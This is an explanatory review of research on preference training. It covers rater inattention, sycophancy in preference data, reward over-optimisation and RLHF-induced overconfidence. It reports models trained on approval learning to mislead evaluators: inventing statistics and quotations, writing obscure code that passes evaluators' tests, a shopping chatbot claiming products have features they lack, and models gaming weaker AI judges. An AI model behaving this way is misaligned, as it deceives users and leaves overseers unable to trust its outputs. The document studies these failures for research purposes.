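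Inattention is the obvious alternative explanation for these inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies also appear among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items, and that they vary with the wording and type of content. This rules out raters who ignored the task altogether but not weak satisficing, since someone can pass an attention check and skim the next item. Other results fit satisficing less well. Krosnick's theory ties it to ability and motivation, but the demographic, psychological and behavioural data on the raters explained almost none of the inconsistency. The researchers suggest a more direct test, showing raters the same two answers in opposite orders, but they analysed only repeats and rewordings in the two datasets.

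People may not remember which answer they preferred. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer as the one the person had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said Lucifer was itself a planet, the participant called it "specific and accurate".

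Since participants could miss the swap, a plausible written justification is poor evidence that a rater had reasons for choosing. Missing it doesn't prove that the original choice was careless, because the swap came after the choice and participants could no longer see the two answers side by side. But the choices were not very reliable either. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56% of pairs, and guessing would have produced about 50% agreement.

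### What guessing does to the training data

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater as someone who judges some pairs of answers carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The coin flips correspond to the extreme form of strong satisficing. Like other random mistakes, they add noise without favouring wrong answers.

Another of Wu's experiments gives some idea of how much guessing a reward model can tolerate. He trained reward models on a public dataset after reversing a random share of its labels. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers for a small model, while a larger model required 33%. A random guess contradicts a careful label only half the time, so these figures correspond to raters guessing on about a third and two thirds of the pairs.

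A developer could easily overlook a smaller amount of guessing by raters. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels, the reward model's accuracy at predicting choices fell by less than one percentage point. As the labels became less informative, the correlation between the model's scores and answer length rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were reversed and they carried no information. A reward model can therefore favour long answers partly because its labels carry little information, even if the raters had no preference for length.

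Developers commonly check raters' work against experts' choices. Liu and colleagues argue that this is inefficient for preferences, because a careful rater and an expert can legitimately disagree. Comparing raters with each other has the same problem. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), 80 raters judged whether each of 50 questions called for a subjective or values-based answer. Their agreement was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper recommends larger samples of raters, which would better estimate the group's opinion but would not show whether any one rater had thought about the question.

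Liu and colleagues propose checking raters against their own earlier choices and paying bonuses based on the results. This can catch guessing. Suppose a rater makes 80% of judgments carefully, always reaches the same verdict when careful, and guesses on the rest. Two ratings of the same pair will then agree 82% of the time, compared with 100% for a rater who is always careful. But a rater who always picks the longer answer will also agree with themselves 100% of the time. Paying for consistency could therefore reward a shortcut that does more damage than guessing, because it biases every label toward longer answers. The objection to experts is much weaker for questions with a checkable answer, and an expert who looks up the facts can find mistakes that repeating the comparison would never reveal.

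### Raters who miss errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how many errors raters miss. They had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to make some answers cautious and others assertive. Crowdworkers then marked the errors they found. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves, to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, the two groups marked the following shares of answers as factually wrong:

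| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did in ordinary answers, and less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. They were less suspicious of answers with a more confident tone, although the researchers found those answers no more accurate.

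The researchers' figures are rough. The 300 answers covered five styles, so each percentage rests on about 60 answers or fewer, and 20.3% is only about a dozen errors. The small rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance. Hosking and colleagues also knew what they were testing. In a similar earlier experiment, they combined several people's error reports by taking the most common verdict. If they did the same here, an error that only one rater in four spotted would not have been counted, and individual raters may have noticed more errors than the table shows.

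Even so, the pattern is close to what we would expect if raters were satisficing, because they did worst on the errors that take work to find. In ordinary answers, the crowdworkers reported irrelevant material and repetition about three fifths as often as the researchers did, and factual errors about one fifth as often. Their instructions included checking facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median pay came to over £13 an hour, so the typical rater spent less than three minutes reading the prompt and both answers and checking for each type of error.

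Most raters were paying attention to the task. In the earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that belonged to a different prompt, and raters scored it below its rival more than 97% of the time. However, they also marked these answers as less factual, though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters form a quick overall impression and let it influence their other judgements. If so, raters partly relied on that impression instead of searching, much as Krosnick's weak satisficer goes through the steps without doing them thoroughly.

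Raters may also miss errors because they don't know enough. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* with 266 misconceptions, such as that sound can travel through a vacuum or that Georgia grows the most peaches in the United States. For each one, a model wrote a persuasive defence and a correction with an explanation, and five crowdworkers chose between the two, making 1,330 comparisons in all. The crowdworkers were told not to consult outside sources.

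The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each claim to be true, which is only a proxy for how likely a person would be to believe it. They also made the false answers unusually convincing by telling the model to deceive, drawing 4,096 attempts per misconception and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The result is therefore evidence of how raters respond to skilled persuasion, but only weak evidence of how often they accept the mistakes in ordinary answers.

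Two figures in the same paper describe the reward model used to train Claude 2, not people. The model scored the false defence above a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", for 95% of misconceptions. When the correction came with an explanation, the false defence scored higher 45% of the time at the hardest level and less often at the other levels. A bare correction is not much use, so the 95% may partly reflect a reasonable preference for answers that include an explanation.

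The crowdworkers in the misconceptions study could not look anything up, so their mistakes are poor evidence of satisficing. Hosking's raters could, so lack of effort is a better explanation for their mistakes. Neither study varied raters' time or pay to separate lack of effort from inability to check. Evaluators in one training experiment had limited time, but without comparing different time limits or pay, it is hard to say how many of the missed errors raters could have caught.

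Working conditions might also change what raters reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to stressful work could gradually shift raters' choices, for example towards emotionally intense and reassuring answers. A worker who moves from labelling disturbing material to comparing chatbot answers might still be under strain from the earlier work. The effects of random bad days would tend to average out, but if everyone on a project worked under the same pressure, their choices could shift in the same direction, and checking whether they agreed would not reveal the problem.

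Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis that distress changes what raters want from an answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators. Public datasets rarely record a rater's workload, breaks or previous tasks, so outsiders would struggle to test the idea directly. Such a shift would differ from satisficing, because a distressed rater might still put in full effort.

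### Raters who prefer a flawed answer

In Hosking's first experiment, one group of people looked for errors in the answers, and a separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the source text lowered it much less. The people who gave the scores may have noticed the factual errors and decided that they mattered little, or they may have missed them, since they were not the ones who had looked for errors.

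Hosking and colleagues also collected overall scores from the people who had checked for errors, and these scores followed the reported errors more closely than those from people who had not been asked to check. This suggests that some of the apparent tolerance for mistakes comes from not looking for them, and that a developer could reduce it by asking raters to check the facts before choosing. But the raters may also have inferred from the list of error types what the researchers cared about. Either way, the weight people give to factual errors depends partly on how they are asked to rate.

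Preferring an answer with a known error can be reasonable. A detailed guide with one wrong date may be more useful than a refusal, and a rater who picks the guide after weighing the two is not satisficing. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human's 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Those figures alone don't show whether the answers people preferred contained errors, or whether people knew about them. To find that out, a researcher would have to point out the error and ask the rater to choose again.

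Raters also reward qualities that have little to do with correctness. In Hosking's data, scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. More assertive answers also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness ratings and scores, and answers written in an uncertain tone scored lowest. Good answers may sound more assertive because they are good, so the correlation doesn't show how much raters reward tone for its own sake. The effect of length is also ambiguous, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs but also gives a hurried rater more claims to check.

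Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset to find out what raters reward when several qualities vary at once. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted the raters' choices from those labels. It was right 71.3% of the time on comparisons not used to fit it, about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data.

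Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so with everything else equal, agreeing with the user would raise that chance from 50% to at most about 56%. Truthfulness also helped. The analysis doesn't separate agreeing with users who were wrong from agreeing with users who were right, which is not a fault.

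In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took comparisons from three datasets, including the one Sharma's team had used, and had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons in Anthropic's dataset and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for votes on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was that the two answers were equally agreeable.

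Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both Anthropic's dataset and Chatbot Arena. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's dataset, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who is rating, what they see and what they are instructed to do.

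The Chatbot Arena result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that users judging their own conversations will reward agreement more than independent raters do. For example, someone who has just described a quarrel with a friend may not welcome being told they were at fault. The result is weak support, though, because the three datasets also differ in their questions, the models that answered them and how the answers were compared.

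Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in both Anthropic's dataset and Chatbot Arena. This is close to the 60% preference for longer answers in the earlier example, which heavy optimisation turned into a near-certainty. The 59% is an average over many kinds of claim, so the real effect should vary from prompt to prompt, and the winning answers may also have been better in other ways. Even if most of the agreement in a dataset is deserved, a model may learn from it that agreement in general earns reward, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out.

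## Experiments that train on approval and measure correctness

A model trained on raters' choices may learn to exploit errors that the raters miss. To test this, researchers have to train a model to win approval, then measure both approval and correctness on the same answers. Human judges are expensive, so most of these experiments use another AI model as the grader for at least part of the work.

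### Reading questions and programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports a widely cited experiment of this kind with human judges. It distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is whether an answer is correct. The human reward is whether a person with limited time judges it correct. The training reward is the automatic score that stands in for the human reward during training.

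One task was reading comprehension. The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. The other task was to write a Python program that solved a difficult problem. A program was correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and a general one trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, but people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise.

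This is very close to Simon's two-valued scale, since a program that passed two tests earned as much as one that passed all of them. It also imitated people well. Its correlation with human judgements was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's judgements and 0.49 between human judgements and correctness.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people with experience of reading and question answering to judge the answers. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged answers from the model before and after training, without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements.

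| Set-up | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

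Evaluators can err by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one, so the first two columns show roughly where the extra approvals went. If correctness did not change in programming, nearly all the extra approvals there went to wrong programs. In the reading task, training with the general reward raised approvals by about 9 points, and about 8 of those went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of correct ones fell by about 5.

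The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise did not come from the model failing different questions. Some of the rise may reflect the model making fewer obvious errors, as in the earlier pass-or-fail example. Before training, for example, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. But if training had only removed obvious errors, correctness should also have risen. Every correct program passes the two easiest tests, so discarding the programs that fail them would raise accuracy on any problem the model could sometimes solve.

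The trained model's wrong answers were harder to catch. In the reading task, it invented statistics and quotations that evaluators found convincing. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the untrained model wrote a clear program that passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, and an evaluator found the mistake in it. The trained model's program for the same problem passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, but it passed all of the evaluator's tests.

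Lack of effort does not explain the evaluators' mistakes. The readers used their full three minutes on answers from before and after the model's training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The evaluators might still have caught more errors with an hour for each answer, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits.

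In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report results on a subset of 160 questions after training on the true reward instead. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell, so measuring approval alone would have made this training look like a failure. The false positive rate rose much less than it had under the other rewards. In the reading task, the model was rewarded for picking the right answer whatever argument it gave, and its unconvincing arguments often left evaluators unsure.

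### Faults in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this experiment and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). When they reran the reading task with the general reward, the training score rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But each trained model answered about 98% of questions with a single letter, either A or B. Even the model that Wen's team had started from chose B 88.5% of the time.

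The likely reason is that the model rarely saw enough of the passage to answer. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that 86–88% of them did not. The reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage.

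Most of the time, then, the model could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not have recognised it, so the model could only improve its score by making its argument sound better. The programming task had a similar but milder fault. The code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

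Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward and without these faults. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, a newer Meta model that accepts much longer inputs, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

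To separate the effects of these changes, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and instructions but hid most of the passage again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. They attribute the original fall in accuracy entirely to the missing text, but with the text hidden again, accuracy no longer fell as the training score rose. The new model, the new instructions or both must therefore also have mattered, and they did not test the two separately.

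The replication by Chandna and colleagues covers one of the three set-ups and has no human evaluators. Even a model that is right 72% of the time might have become better at defending its wrong answers, and testing for that requires human judgements. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users. But they argue that the original experiment is weak evidence of how often it happens when developers train on hired raters' judgements.

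The original team replied that the reward model's flaws were part of the design. They withheld the article from the reward model to imitate a rater with too little time to check a long article. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones. Chandna and colleagues answer that neither choice appears in the original paper. The original team had also cited earlier research in which the judges did not see the whole story, but those judges had other information to help them.

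The reply is reasonable for the reward model, since some raters are hurried, but much weaker for the model in training, since a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to hide the passage from it. The human results are still sound measurements, because people who could see the passage did approve more wrong answers after training. If the run on the true reward used the same shortened passages, its gain in correctness shows that improvement was still possible despite the faults.

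The reading result is best understood as showing that approval and correctness diverge when the grader cannot check an answer and the model usually cannot work it out. The missing text is less of a problem for the programming result, but that result depends on a reward based only on two easy tests.

### A shopping assistant that knows the answer

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated shop to test whether training on approval would stop a model from reporting facts it has. A chatbot helps a customer choose between three products, for example three televisions when the customer needs 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the customer can't, so a customer who rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation doesn't yet know whether its claims were true.

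The researchers measured the customer's actual benefit as well as the rating. A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product. During training, a large language model played the customer and chose one conversation from each pair. When it judged them immediately, satisfaction rose steadily while the customer's actual benefit fell below zero.

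Liang and colleagues then trained a second chatbot on the same task, but this time the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before giving feedback. Two hundred people tried one chatbot or the other:

| Feedback during training | Rating after the chat (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | Benefit to customer | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
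| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, though one led them into bad purchases. A developer looking only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The study with real people did not include an untrained chatbot, so the evidence that training made things worse comes from the simulated customers.

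In a second paper, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at what the models trained on immediate feedback told customers. They varied the table so that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it. Before training, Llama 3 claimed the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where the table showed it didn't, and in 20.9% of cases where the entry was missing. After training, those figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%.

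The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions to estimate what it believed. By this measure, its beliefs changed much less than its claims did. The main problem was that the model had stopped reporting what it knew, so ignorance can't explain this result, though it might explain much of the reading result.

The shop is an extreme case because the customer always hopes to hear "yes", the rater never sees the product, and the training covers only this one narrow task. The habit also barely carried over to one broader test in *RLHS*, where the model's average score for avoiding hallucination (invented or unsupported statements) was 0.44 before training on immediate feedback and 0.43 after.

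Training models to persuade has similar side effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. Despite instructions to stay truthful, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models only to change a listener's beliefs, for example by playing a prosecutor addressing a juror. The models used more misleading strategies, including invented evidence, especially when the listener was hard to persuade.

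### A grader that can see the whole answer

Approval and correctness can diverge even when the problem contains everything needed to check an answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used school-level arithmetic problems to train two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to produce solutions that a fixed AI judge would call correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the answer key. For comparison, Wang also trained both models on the answer key itself.

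For the larger model, judges from one family (Qwen2.5) gave these results after 150 training steps, on 200 problems kept out of training:

| Source of reward | Share the judge accepts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Judge with 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Judge with 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Answer key | – | 61% → 65% |

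On a larger set of 500 problems, training on the answer key raised accuracy by 5.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The model could therefore still improve, but training on the judges' approval did not produce that improvement. Wen and colleagues ran a similar check by training on the true reward, and correctness rose there too.

Flat accuracy is less informative in the smaller model, since even training with the answer key did not clearly improve it. But training with some judges made the model much less accurate. With a judge of about one billion parameters, its accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept almost every answer.

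Most of the errors were ordinary mistakes. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the model worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest of the three judges in the table accepted this answer. That judge accepted about 16–22% of wrong answers at the start of training, depending on the model, and about half by the end. The other two accepted between 76% and 99% by the end.

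Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less by the end of it. That is encouraging for developers who can afford better graders, although even the strongest judge did not improve accuracy. The experiment is a limited guide to commercial assistants because the models were tiny, the judge never changed and there was no KL penalty.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a related result for moral questions, which have no answer key. Training a four-billion-parameter model against an automated judge made the model more decisive without improving its judgement. In a check on arguments written by people, the judge's overall preferences most often matched its preferences about rhetoric, which were its weakest predictor of what people preferred.

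### Why more optimisation can make answers worse

In most of these experiments, the model kept raising its score past an acceptable level, even after the score had stopped tracking what the researchers wanted. The usual name for this is over-optimisation, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how it develops.

The researchers needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. The smaller models were proxies that copied the large model imperfectly, much as an ordinary reward model imperfectly copies its human raters. The researchers then optimised a language model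 against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold reward rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the one it started from, so that d is a kind of distance travelled. With fitted constants a and b, which depend on the proxy and on the method, the gold reward followed

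$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

for best-of-n selection and for reinforcement learning. The first term in each formula is the gain from following the proxy, and the second is the growing cost of its errors. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = a/2b, exactly half of the distance at which all the gains have disappeared. For reinforcement learning, it comes at about 37% of that distance.

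Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results when they extended the test to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak gold reward. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not produce this fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus such noise, and true quality is also normally distributed, with the same spread. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, half a point of true quality. Optimisation improves the answers by less than the proxy score suggests, but it doesn't make them worse. As Gao and colleagues point out, a fall requires noise with a different distribution or another kind of error, such as a proxy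 that overrates unusual answers. This fits the earlier distinction between raters who guess at random and raters who share a bias.

Over-optimisation comes from maximising, so in one respect it is the opposite of satisficing. A model that stopped at a decent proxy score would keep most of the true gains that it loses by searching for a higher one. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as ending training early, and it did not improve the best gold reward available at a given KL distance. A developer who stops training near the peak gold reward is using a stopping rule, as Simon's house seller does, but to avoid the proxy's errors rather than to save effort.

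The gold reward in this study came from a reward model, so the curve shows the scores of two reward models diverging and does not measure correctness. Two later studies that extend the result don't measure correctness either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. Overoptimization therefore occurs even without a separate reward model, and correcting for answer length did not remove it.

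Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely push with a given amount of preference data. In their model, the possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. Once K passes log M, moving further brings no more benefit, and the optimiser may start to exploit the proxy's errors. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 40%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the source of true quality.

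Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of "correct" votes. Accuracy on new problems started slightly below the judge's own accuracy of about 67% and peaked at 72.6%. It then declined while the reward kept rising, and the judge became steadily worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. When the model was trained on the answer key instead, accuracy reached 77.3%.

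Training on a weaker grader's approval first made the model better at mathematics and then made it worse, so this experiment produced both of the outcomes that seemed opposed in the earlier ones. Whether researchers report a gain or a loss can therefore depend on when they stop training. Developers rely on this kind of grading mainly where they have no answer key, so they can't see when accuracy has peaked.

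Kenton and colleagues tried to help the judge by adding a critic. They trained the same model both to solve the problem and to argue that the solution was wrong, and the judge read the solution and the critique before voting. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap to training on the answer key, and accuracy stayed high for many more training steps. But the critic also had an incentive to win the judge's approval. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and longer and led the judge to reject almost every solution, including correct ones. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words to keep the contest balanced.

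## Hedging and overconfidence

Several studies have found that preference training makes models sound more confident than they should. People often complain of the opposite problem, that AI assistants won't commit to an answer. This habit looks like a natural result of training on approval, since "it depends" is hard to fault.

Preference training may not affect every kind of hedging in the same way. There is separate evidence on expressions of doubt about facts, both-sides answers to contested questions, and routine caveats such as advice to see a doctor.

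### Doubt about facts

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine versions of GPT, Claude and Llama 2 that were in use in 2023. With an ordinary prompt, the models nearly always answered without words of certainty or doubt. The researchers then tried 48 other prompts, most of which asked the models to express their certainty. Across these, 20% of answers contained words of certainty and 14% contained words of doubt. The certain answers were right only 53% of the time, though this was better than the 32% for doubtful answers and the 25% expected from guessing.

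People treat an answer that gives no sign of confidence much like a confident one. In one study, 25 people saw trivia questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and said whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on replies like "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on plain openings about as often. When the reply expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

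In a follow-up game, people won a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. One group's AI made five overconfident errors in the first 20 rounds, then expressed certainty and doubt correctly, and the players' accuracy in those well-calibrated rounds was 86%. Another group's AI began by expressing doubt about five correct answers, and those players recovered to 98%. The groups were small, but the result suggests that people take longer to adjust to an overconfident model than to an underconfident one.

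Zhou and colleagues traced the shortage of expressed doubt to preference training. Among three related GPT-3 models, the base model and the one trained on example answers expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the one trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often. Llama 2 showed the same reversal, but that comparison does not separate the effect of RLHF from that of the earlier training on example answers.

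The researchers also examined four public datasets of comparisons. Words of doubt appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones, and words of certainty in 3.0% and 2.7%. Raters therefore mildly preferred plain statements and did not reward explicit claims of certainty. When they compared doubtful texts with plain ones directly, they chose the doubtful texts 9% less often. This is compatible with Hosking and colleagues' finding that raters favour an assertive tone, because an answer can be assertive without words of certainty.

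A reward model trained on these datasets showed a much stronger bias. When Zhou and colleagues tested it on questions about capital cities, plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies expressing certainty 0.82, and replies expressing doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.9-point gap between plain and doubtful replies would mean that raters choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. Part of the difference from the human data is expected, because the answers people compared also differed in many other ways. Still, training a model on this score would discourage it from expressing doubt much more than the raters' choices seem to justify.

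The raters may also have preferred confident answers because they wanted correct ones. Answers that express doubt are wrong more often, so a rater who cares only about correctness will reject more of them. To tell whether raters dislike doubt or errors, researchers have to vary the stated confidence while keeping the answer the same.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models respond to stated confidence. They took answers from a standard test set and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the more confident copy, whether the answer was good or bad. This bias may come from the reward models more than from the raters, because ordinary preference data rarely contains explicit confidence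 scores, so a reward model has little chance to learn when high confidence is justified.

Language models trained on such rewards behaved as expected. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. The ratings were spread over much of the scale before preference training, but afterwards most were near the top. In further experiments with two models on six test sets, standard reinforcement learning generally made the answers more accurate but made the models' stated confidence a less reliable guide to whether those answers were correct.

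Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses it. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer as r̂, and compares that with a running average r̄ of recent scores. With stated confidence s on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

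$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

When the model states 90% confidence, an answer one point above average gains 0.8 points and an answer one point below average loses 0.8. The below-average answer gains 0.8 points if the model states 10% confidence instead.

Both corrections reduced calibration error and kept accuracy about the same as in standard training or raised it. On a set of school mathematics problems, the first correction cut the calibration error of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. Neither correction uses an answer key, which makes them easier to apply. But they teach a model to be confident in answers the grader scores highly, so if the grader overrates a plausible wrong answer, the model will learn to be confident in that answer too.

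### Calibration before and after training

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probability it gives to each possible answer, as well as from its words. They usually summarise the result as expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time has an error of 20 percentage points.

The best-known example is a chart in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

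Base models tend to be well calibrated because of how they learn. Suppose a certain continuation of a text occurs with probability p and the model gives it probability q. The average penalty in standard training on text is then

$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

which is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by matching the true frequency. Preference training has no such property. It rewards a model for giving high-scoring answers more often, whether or not the resulting probabilities match anything.

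Maximising reward can make a model overconfident even if the grader never makes a mistake. Suppose that, for some group of questions, a base model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and each answer is right that often. The model can't tell which questions are the exceptions. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the first answer earns 0.7 on average and the second 0.3. By the formula for the trained model, the first answer's share rises to 89% at β = 3 and 99% at β = 10. At β = 10, accuracy improves from 58% to almost 70% because the model has nearly stopped giving the weaker answer, but the model now gives 99% probability to an answer that is right 70% of the time. This overconfidence results from maximising reward, whether or not the raters disliked doubt.

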